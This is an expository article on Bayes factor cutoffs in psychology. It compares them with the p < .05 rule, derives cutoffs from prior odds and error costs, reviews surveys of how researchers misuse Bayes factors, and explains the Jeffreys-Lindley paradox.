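# Bayes factor cutoffs as decision rules, and whether they repeat the replication problems of p-value cutoffs

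## Bayes factors, cutoffs and the replication problem

A Bayes factor compares two statistical models by how probable the observed data are under each. If the data are eight times as probable under one model as under the other, the Bayes factor is 8. Normally one model, the null, holds that there is no effect, and the other, the alternative, holds that there is one. Harold Jeffreys developed the method in the 1930s for testing scientific hypotheses. Over the past three decades, psychologists have increasingly used it beside or instead of the p-value, the statistic behind most published tests. Many researchers declare for a model once the Bayes factor passes a fixed cutoff, such as 3 or 10. Critics argue that these cutoffs will repeat the damage that an older one, "p below .05", did to psychology.

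### The .05 cutoff and the failed replications

*A Review of Applications of the Bayes Factor in Psychological Research* (Heck, Boehm and colleagues, 2023) introduces the p-value and the Bayes factor with an imaginary experiment. Each of 40 people looks at the backs of two cards, one hiding the number 7 and the other an erotic picture, and guesses which card hides the picture. Twenty-six guess correctly. The null hypothesis is that nobody has extrasensory perception, so each guess has a .50 chance of being right. If that were true, 26 or more correct guesses, or 14 or fewer, would occur in about 8 of 100 repetitions. The p-value, which is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if the null were true, is therefore .08.

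By convention, researchers in psychology and medicine declare an effect when the p-value falls below .05. Under that rule, 27 correct guesses count as an effect, with a p-value of .04, but 26 do not. For a researcher who runs a single planned test, the rule has a false positive rate (how often it declares an effect when the null is true) of at most 5 percent.

People who use p-values in their work often read too much into them. Gigerenzer (2004) describes a study in which psychology students and their teachers judged six statements, all false, about the meaning of a test result with p = .01. *Abandon Statistical Significance* (McShane, Gal and colleagues, 2017) reports that none of the 44 students and only 6 of the 30 professors and lecturers who taught statistics marked all six as false. The slides for *Moving to a World Beyond p<0.05* (Lazar, Schirm and Wasserstein, 2020) show the American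 Statistical Association's informal definition of the p-value with a science journalist's comment that it is "about as clear as mud".

Journals nonetheless used the rule to screen results. McShane and colleagues write that a result first had to reach .05, and that people considered the earlier evidence, the plausibility of the mechanism or the quality of the design only afterwards, often briefly. Many people also believed that a result that met the rule was sure to recur in a new study. McShane and colleagues name two papers that helped to end that confidence. In the first, Carney and colleagues reported in 2010 that holding a dominant posture changes a person's hormones and appetite for risk. The second, by the social psychologist Daryl Bem in 2011, reported experiments on sensing future events and inspired the card example. Such cases, together with theoretical work, made it clear that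 researchers can easily get significant results from pure noise. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, repeated 100 published studies and got a significant result in a little over a third of them.

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, and their studies have a power of .50. Power is how often a rule declares an effect when an effect of a stated size exists. The researchers will declare 50 real effects and 45 false ones, which are 5 percent of the remaining 900. The false share, the proportion of declared effects for which the null is true, is then 47 percent. Textbooks concentrate on the results that passed, so the error rate of 5 percent per test does not apply to the findings in them. Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, a blog post by a critic of default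 Bayesian methods, makes the same point.

The p-value cutoff also changed researchers' behavior. It favored many small, noisy studies over a few large, careful ones, because the small studies are more likely to produce at least one significant result. When a noisy estimate is significant, it tends to be too large and often has the wrong sign. Wasserstein, Schirm and Lazar's *Moving to a World Beyond “p < 0.05”* (2019), an editorial in the American Statistical Association's journal, adds that sorting results into worthy and unworthy leads authors to publish selectively and makes readers treat p = .049 and p = .051 as different in kind.

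### What a Bayes factor measures

A p-value is computed from the null hypothesis alone, whereas a Bayes factor also requires a specific alternative. The hypothesis "some people have extrasensory perception" gives no definite probability to 26 correct guesses until a researcher states how strong the ability might be. The researcher does this with a prior on effect size, which assigns a weight to each possible effect size before anyone has seen the data. In the card experiment, the effect size is the chance of a correct guess.

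Heck and colleagues try two priors. A believer who expects the ability to be weak might spread the weight evenly over chances from .50 to .60. The probability of exactly 26 correct guesses is .021 if the chance is .50, .058 if it is .55 and .106 if it is .60, and the average over the whole range is .0597. Under the null there is nothing to average, since the chance is exactly .50 and the probability of the data is .0211. Dividing the one by the other gives

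BF10 = .0597 / .0211 = 2.83.

The data are nearly three times as probable under weak extrasensory perception as under guessing. The subscript in BF10 shows the order of division, alternative over null, and BF01 is the reciprocal, 1/BF10.

An average such as .0597 is a marginal likelihood, the probability of the data under a model as a whole. Writing θ for the effect size and π(θ) for the prior on it, the general form is

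BF10 = P(data | alternative) / P(data | null), where P(data | alternative) = ∫ P(data | θ) π(θ) dθ.

*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995), the review that renewed interest in the method, contrasts this averaging, which includes values of θ that fit badly, with the ordinary likelihood ratio, which uses only the best-fitting value. Here that value is 26/40, or .65, and comparing it with the null would give a ratio of 6.2.

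The second prior, which might suit someone with no idea how strong the ability is, spreads the weight evenly over chances of a correct guess from 0 to 1. All 41 possible outcomes, from no correct guesses to 40, then have the same probability, 1/41 or .0244, and the Bayes factor falls to 1.16. About 70 percent of this prior's weight is on chances that fit 26 correct guesses worse than pure guessing does. The same results from 40 people therefore give some support to a weak ability but almost none to an ability of unspecified strength.

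Many users never choose a prior on effect size, because their software uses a default prior unless they specify another. For differences between two group means, the default is often a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, with a scale of 0.707. This puts half of the prior probability on differences smaller than 0.707 standard deviations in either direction. Replication Index compares conventional priors like this one to the .05 rule, because researchers adopt both whatever question they are studying.

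A Bayes factor on its own does not give the probability that an effect exists. For that a researcher needs the prior odds, how probable one model is relative to the other before the data, and the rule

posterior odds = BF10 × prior odds,

where the posterior odds are the same ratio after the data. With even prior odds, the Bayes factor of 2.83 gives the weak ability a probability of .74, and the 1.16 from the wide prior gives its version .54. Heck and colleagues think even odds too generous for extrasensory perception. If the alternative starts at a probability of .10, the posterior probabilities are .24 and .11. The Bayes factors are the same in both calculations, and in the second the null remains much the better bet.

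### From verbal scales to cutoffs

Jeffreys (1935), in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, complained that scientists called a difference significant when it exceeded "a certain rather arbitrary multiple of the standard error", and looked for something more principled. But a reader with a Bayes factor of 6 still wants to know whether 6 is a lot, and the second edition of his book, Jeffreys (1948), *Theory of Probability*, supplied a scale. Jeffreys put the null in the numerator, so his values get smaller as the evidence against the null gets stronger. When the ratio is inverted, the grades change at 3.2, 10, 31.6 and 100, which are successive half-powers of ten.

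Jeffreys was more cautious about his scale than later users have been. He wrote that odds of about 3 to 1 "would be hardly worth mentioning in support of a new discovery". He thought strong confidence that a result would survive future investigation began at 10, and he treated 100 as the limit for rejecting the null unconditionally. He also thought that an error of a factor of 3 in the Bayes factor would seldom affect what a scientist did next, so he is unlikely to have meant 2.8 and 3.6 to lead to different verdicts.

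Kass and Raftery merged two of Jeffreys's grades and proposed their own scale, which required a Bayes factor of 20, rather than 10, for strong evidence. They called such categories a rough description of scientific standards of evidence, which may vary with context, and cited an argument that forensic evidence alone should decide a criminal trial only if the posterior odds reach 1,000. Lee and Wagenmakers revised Jeffreys's wording in a 2014 textbook on Bayesian modeling in cognitive science. Their version, as given on the *Jeffreys scale* page of Statlect, an online statistics textbook, replaces "substantial" with "moderate" and "decisive" with "extreme", and its boundaries are round numbers.

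| BF10 | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Lee and Wagenmakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | bare mention | bare mention | anecdotal |
| 3 to 10 | substantial | positive | moderate |
| 10 to 20 | strong | positive | strong |
| 20 to 30 | strong | strong | strong |
| 30 to 100 | very strong | strong | very strong |
| 100 to 150 | decisive | strong | extreme |
| above 150 | decisive | very strong | extreme |

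(Jeffreys's boundaries at 3.2 and 31.6 appear here as 3 and 30.)

The scales disagree about the labels and about where strong evidence begins, but all three have a boundary at or near 3. Fordellone, Schiattarella and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Rules in Frequentist and Bayesian Hypothesis Testing*, keep it too, though they call the range from 3 to 10 only "weak to moderate". Jeffreys used the boundary to mark the end of evidence barely worth a mention. Once the next band up was called "moderate evidence", it was easy to read the same boundary as the point where a finding starts. Software encourages this reading. Quantargo's *interpret_bf* documents an R function that takes a Bayes factor and returns a label, "moderate" for anything above 3 and up to 10. The default setting is named after Jeffreys, although the wording is Lee and Wagenmakers's. Heck and colleagues add a footnote that their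 own labels are subjective interpretations with no fixed reference values behind them, but a function that returns one word per interval can't include such a caveat.

In practice, researchers usually use the cutoff of 3 as a three-way rule. They decide for the alternative when BF10 is above 3, decide for the null when it is below 1/3, and call anything in between undecided. A BF10 of 1/3 is a BF01 of 3, so the two cutoffs require equally strong evidence. The rule has an advantage over the .05 cutoff because it gives different verdicts when there is no effect and when the study was too small to find one. A p-value above .05 can mean either, and researchers regularly mistake the second for the first.

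Bayes factor cutoffs are as abrupt as p-value cutoffs, though. With the prior restricted to success rates of .50 to .60, 26 correct guesses give a Bayes factor of 2.83, which counts as undecided. One more correct guess raises it to 3.66, which counts as moderate evidence for extrasensory perception. The same guess lowers the p-value from .08 to .04, below the usual .05 cutoff.

Mac Giolla and Ly (2019), in *What to do with all these Bayes factors*, found that a lie detection study had used the labels as cutoffs. The study reported 22 Bayes factors, 19 of which lay between 1/3 and 3 and so counted as weak. The other three were 3.58, 3.64 and, in favor of the null, 4.76. The study's researchers then concluded that one hypothesis had partial support and another had none. Mac Giolla and Ly compared Bayes factors on either side of the cutoff at 3. With even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 2.8 gives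 the alternative a probability of 74 percent, and one of 3.58 gives it 78 percent. They advise researchers to report Bayes factors without the labels.

### The charge against Bayes factor cutoffs

Several critics of the .05 rule anticipated this problem. McShane and colleagues object to making publication depend on any statistical cutoff, including one for Bayes factors. Retraction Watch's *Time to say goodbye to “statistically significant” and embrace uncertainty, say statisticians* (2019) reported that the 2019 editorial recommended dropping the phrase "statistically significant", a day after more than 800 researchers had signed a similar call in *Nature*. The editorial also warned that "we must not begin arbitrarily categorizing other statistical measures (such as Bayes factors)". Gelman (2020), in *What’s the American Statistical Association gonna say in their Task Force*, argued that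 people use cutoffs to gloss over real uncertainty, whatever the statistic.

Researchers still find it hard to give up yes-or-no verdicts. Lakens (2024), in *How were we supposed to move beyond p < .05*, examined the proposed replacements and pointed out that one of them, a test against the smallest clinically meaningful effect, still ends in a yes-or-no claim from a p-value. If researchers are going to keep using cutoffs, it matters whether a cutoff works better on a Bayes factor than on a p-value. Defenders say it does, because a Bayes factor compares the null with a stated alternative and can support either one. There are five separate complaints against Bayes factor cutoffs, and some could be right even if others are wrong.

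1. The cutoff hides the prior odds and the costs of error. Mac Giolla and Ly suppose, for illustration, that only 8 percent of the cues to lying that researchers study are real. A Bayes factor of 3.58 then leaves the alternative at 24 percent, and it would take 11.5 to reach even odds. A fixed cutoff also builds in one trade-off between false alarms and missed effects for every study, whatever each mistake would cost.

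2. The cutoff lets through weak results. Even from even prior odds, a Bayes factor of 3 leaves the null with a probability of one in four.

3. The cutoff rewards selective reporting, which means running several analyses or studies and reporting only those that pass. A researcher can search for a Bayes factor above 3 as easily as for a p-value below .05.

4. The cutoff rewards peeking. A researcher who practices optional stopping checks the data as they arrive and stops once the cutoff is passed, so that a lucky run early in the study can become its result.

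5. The verdicts are unstable. A different prior on effect size, or a few more participants, can move a result across the line. The repeat rate, how often a result that passed a cutoff would pass it again in a new study of the same design, may then be as disappointing as it was for results with p below .05.

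## Measuring evidence and making a decision

A researcher can report a Bayes factor so that readers know how far the data should shift the odds between two models. A researcher can also use it to choose a model and act on the choice, for instance by announcing an effect, dropping a line of research or adopting a treatment. The Bayes factor is enough for reporting, but the choice also depends on how plausible each model was beforehand and how bad each possible mistake would be. The complaint that a cutoff hides the prior odds and the harm from mistakes is about making this choice.

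### Evidence without a verdict

Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015), in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, treat the Bayes factor purely as a measure of evidence. They define the evidence in data as the change the data make to our evaluation of a theory. If probabilities represent beliefs, that change is the Bayes factor, and a skeptic and a believer should both multiply their odds by it. They argue that significance tests were designed for making decisions, such as rejecting a hypothesis, but that scientists read the results as degrees of evidence.

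On this account, evidence for a hypothesis is always relative to a rival hypothesis. Morey and colleagues imagine security footage from a breakfast restaurant that shows 50 pieces of toast falling on the floor, 30 of them landing butter side down. Using a prior that favors chances near one half, they compare the hypothesis that toast tends to land butter side down with two rivals. The Bayes factor in its favor is about 1.6 against the hypothesis that toast lands either way equally often, and 9.8 against the hypothesis that it tends to land butter side up. A researcher with a cutoff of 3 would be undecided after the first comparison but would accept the butter-side-down hypothesis after the second, from the same data. Both Bayes factors are correct, but the 9.8 doesn't justify concluding that toast tends to land butter side down, because that comparison left out an even chance, under which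 the data were nearly as probable.

Morey and colleagues therefore distinguish comparing models from selecting one. Selecting a model means treating it as good enough for some purpose, and a Bayes factor can't establish that. The best of the models compared may still fit the data badly, and someone may later propose a better one. Morey and colleagues write that how people use evidence is a separate issue from how they weigh it, and they leave its use to others. The standard tool for deciding how to use evidence is decision theory.

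### The rule that minimizes expected loss

Suppose a researcher must either claim an effect or not claim it. There are two possible mistakes. A false claim announces an effect when the null is true, and a miss fails to announce an effect that exists. Let F be the cost of a false claim and M the cost of a miss, and let correct choices cost nothing. The expected loss of each action is the cost of the mistake it risks times the probability, given the data, of making that mistake:

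expected loss of claiming = F × P(null | data)

expected loss of not claiming = M × P(alternative | data).

Claiming is the better choice when its expected loss is smaller, which happens when

P(alternative | data) / P(null | data) > F / M.

The left side is the posterior odds, which equal BF10 times the prior odds. Dividing both sides by the prior odds gives a cutoff for the Bayes factor itself:

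BF10 > [P(null) / P(alternative)] × [F / M].

The right cutoff is the prior odds for the null multiplied by how many times worse a false claim is than a miss. It does not depend on the number of participants, because the Bayes factor already reflects how much data there is. The table gives the cutoff for several combinations of these two values.

| Prior probability of the alternative | False claim costs one third as much as a miss | Equal costs | False claim costs 3 times as much | False claim costs 10 times as much |
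|---|---|---|---|---|
| .75 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 1 | 3.3 |
| .50 | 0.33 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| .25 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| .10 | 3 | 9 | 27 | 90 |

A cutoff of 3 is right in three of these sixteen cases. In the first, the researcher gives the two models even odds and considers a false claim three times as bad as a miss. In the second, they consider the two mistakes equally bad but give the alternative model a one in four chance. In the third, they give the alternative a one in ten chance and consider a miss worse than a false claim. A cutoff of 10 needs a different justification, such as even odds and a false claim ten times as bad as a miss.

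The same reasoning covers the three-way rule, which leaves Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 undecided, if indecision also carries a loss. Let that loss be U, and let a false claim and a false verdict for the null each carry a loss of C. The researcher should then declare for a model only when the probability that it is wrong is below U/C. If indecision is a quarter as bad as an error, declaring for either model requires a probability above .75 for that model, which at even prior odds means a Bayes factor above 3 or below 1/3. The three-way rule therefore has a coherent basis too, but a narrow one, because it depends on these particular prior odds and losses.

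### When the odds or the costs differ

The card experiment on extrasensory perception shows what happens when these conditions fail. With a prior probability of .10 for the weak ability, the Bayes factor of 2.83 from 26 correct guesses raised its probability to only .24. After 27 correct guesses, the Bayes factor would be 3.66, and a researcher with a cutoff of 3 would announce extrasensory perception even though its probability was .29 and the null was still about two and a half times as probable. If a false claim is three times as bad as a miss, the expected loss is 2.13 times the loss from a miss if the researcher makes the announcement, and 0.29 times that loss if not. With this prior and these losses, the researcher should have used a Bayes factor cutoff of 27.

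The three-way rule does no better here. With the same prior probability of .10, and if indecision is a quarter as bad as an error, the cutoffs move from 1/3 and 3 to 3 and 27. The Bayes factor of 2.83 then falls below the lower cutoff, so the right verdict is for the null. The data still favor extrasensory perception, but too weakly to overcome the initial doubt.

Errors in the opposite direction are just as possible. Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, contrast basic research with a trial of a therapy that might save lives. Wrongly rejecting the therapy could be a disaster, while wrongly adopting it may do little harm. In basic research, a false discovery may be worse than a missed one, because other researchers can go on gathering evidence. If missing a good therapy is ten times as bad as adopting a useless one, and the prior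 odds are even, the cutoff is a Bayes factor of 0.1. A doctor should then adopt the therapy even when the data are five times as probable under the null as under the alternative. A researcher who waited for a Bayes factor of 3 would reject treatments that patients ought to get.

### Putting numbers on the costs

The formula is easier to derive than to apply because few researchers have stated how bad a false claim would be. Schad and colleagues work through two examples, assigning a utility, or value, to each of the four outcomes. The costs in the formula are differences between these utilities. In the first example a true discovery is worth 1, a false discovery −1.5, a correct refusal to claim one 0.5 and a miss −0.5. A false claim is therefore 2 units worse than the correct choice when the null is true, and a miss is 1.5 units worse when the alternative is true. At even odds the cutoff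 is 2/1.5, or 1.33. In the second example the values are 10, −50, 5 and −5, which gives 55/15, or 3.67. Schad and colleagues acknowledge that both sets of numbers are arbitrary, but add that the usual conventions are too, and that anyone who adopts one unknowingly accepts a set of utilities.

They also show how to find a cutoff by simulation. They generated 500 small experiments, each with 15 people whose response times were recorded twice in each of two conditions, and gave each experiment an even chance of containing a real effect. The real effects were mostly large. A cutoff of 10 led to no false claims and detected 48 percent of the real effects. When there was no effect, the Bayes factor fell below 1/10 in 13 percent of experiments and left the other 87 percent undecided.

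Schad and colleagues then applied their second set of utilities to the same experiments. Claiming a discovery whenever the alternative was more probable than the null gave an average utility of 2.50 per experiment, and a cutoff of 10 gave 3.56. The average was highest at a cutoff of 7. The formula puts the best cutoff at 3.67 for the same utilities and prior odds, but the difference is probably due to chance. Few of the simulated Bayes factors lie between 3.67 and 7, and one false claim among them offsets almost four true ones. Schad and colleagues note that more simulations would smooth the curve of average utility across cutoffs. The choice between 7 and 10 mattered little, because a cutoff of 7 detected 52 percent of the real effects, again without false claims.

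This procedure takes a lot of computing time, so they suggest running it once for a whole research program instead of for every study. The hardest part is measuring the harm of a false finding, and there is no agreed way to do that yet. They mention counting the citations the finding receives as one possibility. Until there is an agreed method, they would often prefer researchers to publish the Bayes factor without making a decision, so that readers can apply their own utilities.

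One of their examples shows why published results are more useful than verdicts. They collected ten data sets on how fast people read certain ungrammatical sentences, where specialists regard a small effect as well established. Only one of the ten gave a Bayes factor above 3 for the effect under any of the priors they tried. When they combined the ten estimates, the Bayes factor exceeded 100. Someone with only the ten verdicts would have seen one finding and nine studies without one, and could not have recovered the combined result.

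### Whether every fixed cutoff is arbitrary

The formula makes the objection that fixed cutoffs are arbitrary more precise. A single cutoff is right for all studies only if the product of the prior odds for the null and the cost ratio is the same in all of them, and there is no reason to expect this. Claims about extrasensory perception and claims about reading speed have very different prior odds, and a false claim about a drug does more harm than a false claim about reaction times.

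The blog *The Pathological Science* made a related argument in 2017 about the journal *Comprehensive Results in Social Psychology*, whose reviewer guidelines recommended accepting a hypothesis once its Bayes factor exceeded 3. It argued that deciding by Bayes factor alone fixes neither of the two error probabilities a reader might care about. One is the false positive rate, which a p-value cutoff controls, and the other is the probability that this particular conclusion is wrong, given the data and the priors. The blog recommends stating prior probabilities and deciding on the posterior probability. In the formula, this lets the prior odds vary from study to study and holds only the cost ratio constant. Requiring a posterior probability of .75 treats a false claim as three times as bad as a miss, and requiring .95 treats it as 19 times as bad.

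Other critics object to any sharp cutoff. Segal (2019), in *Towards replicability with confidence intervals for the exceedance probability*, observes that a test based on Bayes factors needs a cutoff just as a test based on p-values does, and concludes that Bayes factors are "prone to similar misuses". This brief remark does not establish which misuses carry over. Segal proposes setting the cutoff on the size of the effect instead. A researcher chooses the smallest effect that would matter and estimates the probability, with a confidence interval, that an exact repetition of the study would produce an estimate above it. People in the field can discuss this cutoff in units they understand, such as milliseconds or test scores.

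van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, go further. They argue that a single study rarely gives definitive evidence, so no cutoff can separate good results from bad, whether researchers apply it to p-values or to Bayes factors. They also reject the question that the cutoff answers. Effects of interest are rarely exactly zero, and with finite data nobody can tell a zero effect from a very small one. They would rather ask whether a study got the direction of the effect right. If they are correct, the formula still works, but "false claim" has to mean something other than announcing an effect that is exactly zero, such as announcing an effect in the wrong direction or one too small to matter. The researcher would have to compare different models.

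These are good objections to a universal cutoff, and they apply equally to p < .05, which researchers also use without regard to plausibility or the consequences of error. But a cutoff doesn't have to be arbitrary, because the formula gives one for any study whose prior odds and error consequences someone is willing to state. And if an author uses the wrong cutoff, a reader who knows that BF10 was 3.66 and accepts the author's prior on effect size can multiply the Bayes factor by different prior odds and reach a different conclusion. A p-value of .04 alone doesn't allow this, because it is calculated only under the null hypothesis.

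### The case for a shared cutoff

If researchers set cutoffs from their own odds and utilities, someone with a Bayes factor of 4 can find plausible values that put the cutoff at 3.5. A cutoff that the field has agreed on beforehand removes this freedom. Particle physicists, for example, announce a new particle only when the signal lies at least five standard deviations above the background. They made this cutoff much stricter than p < .05 because they search in many places and a false discovery would be embarrassing and expensive. Schad and colleagues suggest that research communities could similarly agree on utilities, as they now agree on cutoffs. Editors could then choose a stricter or more liberal policy and state its assumptions.

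The loss from a shared cutoff also depends on how much the plausibility of hypotheses varies within the field. Suppose the right cutoff for a study is 3, because the prior odds are even and a false claim is three times as bad as a miss, but the journal requires 6. The journal's rule matters only if the Bayes factor falls between 3 and 6, and even just below 6, following it increases the expected loss by less than half the loss from a miss. The loss from announcing extrasensory perception after 27 correct guesses was about four times as large, because the prior odds were so far from even. A shared cutoff is tolerable within a field whose hypotheses are about equally plausible, but does harm when people apply it to both surprising and expected claims.

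A fixed cutoff also helps researchers plan a study, because someone has to decide how much data is enough, preferably before seeing any. Journals that publish Registered Reports have made this a rule. Their editors and reviewers assess the research plan before data collection, and the journal commits to publishing the study whatever the result. Taylor & Francis's *Guidance on submitting a Registered Report* asks authors who use Bayes factors to guarantee that they will collect data until the Bayes factor is at least 6 in favor of either the experimental hypothesis or the null. Springer's *Registered report guidelines* for its Discover journals, BMC Biology's *Registered Reports* page and MDPI's *Registered Reports* instructions set the same value. The wording is almost identical in all four, so they probably come from one template and are not four independent judgments in favor of 6. All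 four also ask authors to specify the distribution that represents their theory's predictions. Springer, BMC Biology and MDPI let authors with limited resources set a maximum sample size at which they will stop regardless of the Bayes factor.

At even odds, a Bayes factor of 6 gives the favored model a probability of .86. For an effect with a prior probability of .10, it gives .40, so an author who satisfies the rule and claims the effect could still be more likely wrong than right. The rule is stricter than the cutoff of 3 but also ignores prior odds. It does less harm in a Registered Report than elsewhere because the journal uses it to make sure that the study is informative, not to decide which results to publish, which is the use of cutoffs that McShane and colleagues objected to. A journal that accepts ordinary submissions when the Bayes factor exceeds 3 does select results by a cutoff.

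### What researchers write

Researchers who use Bayes factors often confuse evidence with decisions. Wong, Kiers and Tendeiro (2022), in *On the Potential Mismatch Between the Function of the Bayes Factor*, looked for eight questionable practices in 73 psychology papers that tested a null hypothesis with Bayes factors. In 56.2 percent of the papers, the researchers stated outright that an effect existed or did not exist. In 17.8 percent, they treated the Bayes factor as the posterior odds. One paper, for example, reported a BF01 of 5.88 and concluded that the absence of a correlation was about six times as likely as its presence. That is true only if the prior odds were even, and none of the papers in this group gave prior odds.

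Another 12.3 percent took a large Bayes factor to mean a large effect, or a small one to mean a small effect. Wong and colleagues illustrate the mistake with two imaginary studies analyzed under the usual default prior. One has 34 participants and an observed effect of 0.14 standard deviations, and the other has 738 participants and an effect of 0.07. Both give a BF01 of 4, but the evidence for the null reflects mostly uncertainty in the small study and a tiny effect in the large one. A researcher deciding whether to pursue the effect would want to know which, and can't learn this from the Bayes factor. Wong and colleagues also surveyed 108 people, including psychologists, methodologists and applied researchers from other fields, and found that their understanding of Bayes factors varied. The misunderstandings that most worried Wong and colleagues were reading the Bayes factor as posterior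 odds and forgetting that the evidence is relative to a rival hypothesis.

In 2024 the three researchers and two colleagues, one of them Morey, extended the survey to 167 articles published since 2010. They found at least one questionable practice in 89.2 percent of the articles and at least two in 62.3 percent. The most common, also found in 62.3 percent, was describing the evidence for one model without mentioning the model it was compared with. In 35.3 percent of the articles, researchers declared an effect present or absent based on the Bayes factor, and in 20.4 percent they treated the Bayes factor as posterior odds. Only 5.4 percent interpreted their results through label ranges alone, for example by writing that a Bayes factor was above 10 and therefore "strong" without giving its value.

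The figure of 89.2 percent sounds worse than it is, because some of the omissions it counts may be mere shorthand. The survey team suggests that people tire of repeating "relative to the alternative" in every sentence. Flatly stating that an effect exists is also a smaller fault when the Bayes factor is reported alongside, as it usually is, because readers can then judge for themselves. But in 29.9 percent of the articles, the researchers never said which prior on effect size they had used, so readers know how strongly the data favored the alternative but not what the alternative was.

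In the larger survey, researchers seldom took an inconclusive Bayes factor as proof of no effect, a mistake they often make with nonsignificant p-values. The team found 429 Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 in the running text of the 167 articles, and researchers had read only 14 of them as showing no effect. The mistake appeared in six articles (3.6 percent), compared with 16 of 73 (21.9 percent) in the earlier survey. Better practice can't explain the drop, because the larger sample includes all 73 of those articles. The team had revised its criteria and this time assessed the abstracts separately. Because such counts depend heavily on how strictly the graders read, the surveys are better evidence that researchers often turn Bayes factors into verdicts than of exactly how often they do so.

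## How a Bayes factor cutoff compares with a p-value cutoff

In the card experiment, the 27th correct guess took the Bayes factor above 3 and the p-value below .05. More generally, for a study of a given size, requiring a Bayes factor above 3 is usually the same as requiring a p-value below some threshold. For a standard test, a short calculation gives that threshold.

### Converting one cutoff into the other

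Suppose n people each provide one score, such as the difference between their response times in two conditions. The scores vary around the true effect with a known standard deviation, which is the unit for effect sizes. The null hypothesis is that the effect is zero, and the alternative gives it a standard normal prior, a bell curve centered on zero with about two thirds of its weight between −1 and 1. The z-value is the average score divided by its standard error, 1/√n, and a two-sided p-value of .05 corresponds to a z-value of 1.96 or −1.96.

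Under the null, the observed average varies around zero with variance 1/n. Under the alternative its variance is 1 + 1/n, because the true effect also varies. Dividing the height of the alternative's bell curve at the observed average by the height of the null's gives

BF10 = (1 + n)^(−1/2) × exp[(z²/2) × n/(n + 1)].

Pawel and Held (2026), in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, list the general version of this formula for a normal prior of any width. It contains only z and n. In studies of the same size, then, a larger z in either direction always means a larger Bayes factor and a smaller p-value, and the two statistics rank all possible results in the same order. Setting BF10 to 3 and solving for z gives

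z² = [(n + 1)/n] × [2 ln 3 + ln(1 + n)].

With 100 participants, BF10 equals 3 when z² = 1.01 × (2.197 + 4.615) = 6.88, so z is 2.62 and the p-value is .0087. Declaring an effect when BF10 exceeds 3 therefore gives the same verdict on every possible data set of 100 people as declaring an effect when p is below .0087.

| Participants | z at BF10 = 3 | p at BF10 = 3 | p at BF10 = 10 | BF10 at p = .05 |
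|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.35 | .019 | .0046 | 1.36 |
| 50 | 2.50 | .012 | .0032 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 2.62 | .0087 | .0023 | 0.67 |
| 1,000 | 3.02 | .0025 | .0007 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 3.38 | .0007 | .0002 | 0.07 |

The equivalent p-value falls as the study grows. With this prior, a Bayes factor cutoff of 3 is always stricter than p < .05, because the equivalent p-value peaks at .029, for a study of four people. The last column converts p-value cutoffs to Bayes factor cutoffs. In a study of 100 people, p < .05 is equivalent to a Bayes factor cutoff of 0.67, so some of the effects declared significant rest on data that slightly favor the null.

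Shively and Walker (2013), in *On the Equivalence between Bayesian and Classical Hypothesis Testing*, proved that the equivalence does not depend on the standard normal prior. For a two-sided test of an average, a Bayes factor cutoff with any prior symmetric around zero is an ordinary significance test, and the prior and the cutoff only determine that test's false positive rate. The proof covers the t-test, which researchers use when they estimate the standard deviation from the data. It also applies to the usual software settings, because the default Cauchy prior is symmetric. If the alternative allows effects in only one direction, the prior can have any shape.

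Equally strict Bayes factor and p-value cutoffs reduce power by the same amount. Suppose the true effect is 0.28 standard deviations. A study of 100 people will detect it 80 percent of the time with a cutoff of p < .05, but 57 percent of the time with either a Bayes factor cutoff of 3 or a cutoff of p < .0087.

If effects that pass a Bayes factor cutoff of 3 replicate better than effects that pass p < .05, part of the improvement comes from the stricter cutoff, and a lower p-value cutoff would produce that part too. Among studies of the same size and design, a suitably lower p-value cutoff would produce all of the improvement, because both rules would select the same results. Any further advantage has to come from how the Bayes factor treats studies of different sizes, from its use as evidence for the null, or from how it behaves when researchers search their data or stop early.

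### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

With a large enough sample, the two methods can contradict each other. In the formula, the exponential part depends almost entirely on z, because n/(n + 1) is close to 1 in all but the smallest studies. The other part, (1 + n)^(−1/2), shrinks as the study grows. If z stays at 1.96 while n increases, the p-value remains .05 but the Bayes factor increasingly favors the null. BF01 is 1.5 for 100 participants, 4.6 for 1,000 and 14.7 for 10,000. If the null and the alternative start out equally likely, the null has a 94 percent probability at 10,000 participants, although the p < .05 cutoff would reject it.

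Jeffreys described this divergence in 1939, and Dennis Lindley made it famous in a 1957 paper that called it a paradox. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) notes that it arises for almost any prior. For any fixed p-value, however small, the Bayes factor for the null grows without limit as n does.

A Bayes factor can favor the null at a z-value of 1.96 because it averages over the prior. With 1,000 participants, that z-value means an observed effect of only 0.062 standard deviations. About 95 percent of the standard normal prior's weight is on larger effects, and most of those are so much larger that they make the observed average practically impossible. The null predicts an average within a few hundredths of zero, so it fits the data better. *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics* (2013) calls the part of the formula that shrinks as the sample grows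 the "Ockham factor", after the principle that favors simple explanations, because it counts against an alternative that spreads its weight over many effect sizes.

Suppose a city records 49,581 newborn boys and 48,870 girls, so that 50.36 percent are boys. Under the null that boys and girls are equally likely, the p-value is .023. Against an alternative that spreads its weight evenly over all percentages from 0 to 100, the Bayes factor favors the null by 19 to 1. But that alternative is unrealistic, because it treats 90 percent boys as being as plausible as 51 percent. If the alternative covers only the range from 50 to 52 percent, the Bayes factor favors it by 2.6 to 1. The 19 to 1 result is calculated correctly but depends on a badly chosen prior, and such a prior does more harm in large samples.

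The paradox is also less alarming when we consider how such data could arise. *Resolving Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (2025) points out that if the effect is real, z can't stay fixed as the sample grows. A true effect of 0.1 standard deviations gives a z of about 1 with 100 participants and about 10 with 10,000. A z of 1.96 from 10,000 people therefore means either that there is no effect and the researcher was a little unlucky, or that the effect is tiny. A p-value just below .05 is weak evidence in a study that large, but a rule that ignores sample size treats it like any other significant result.

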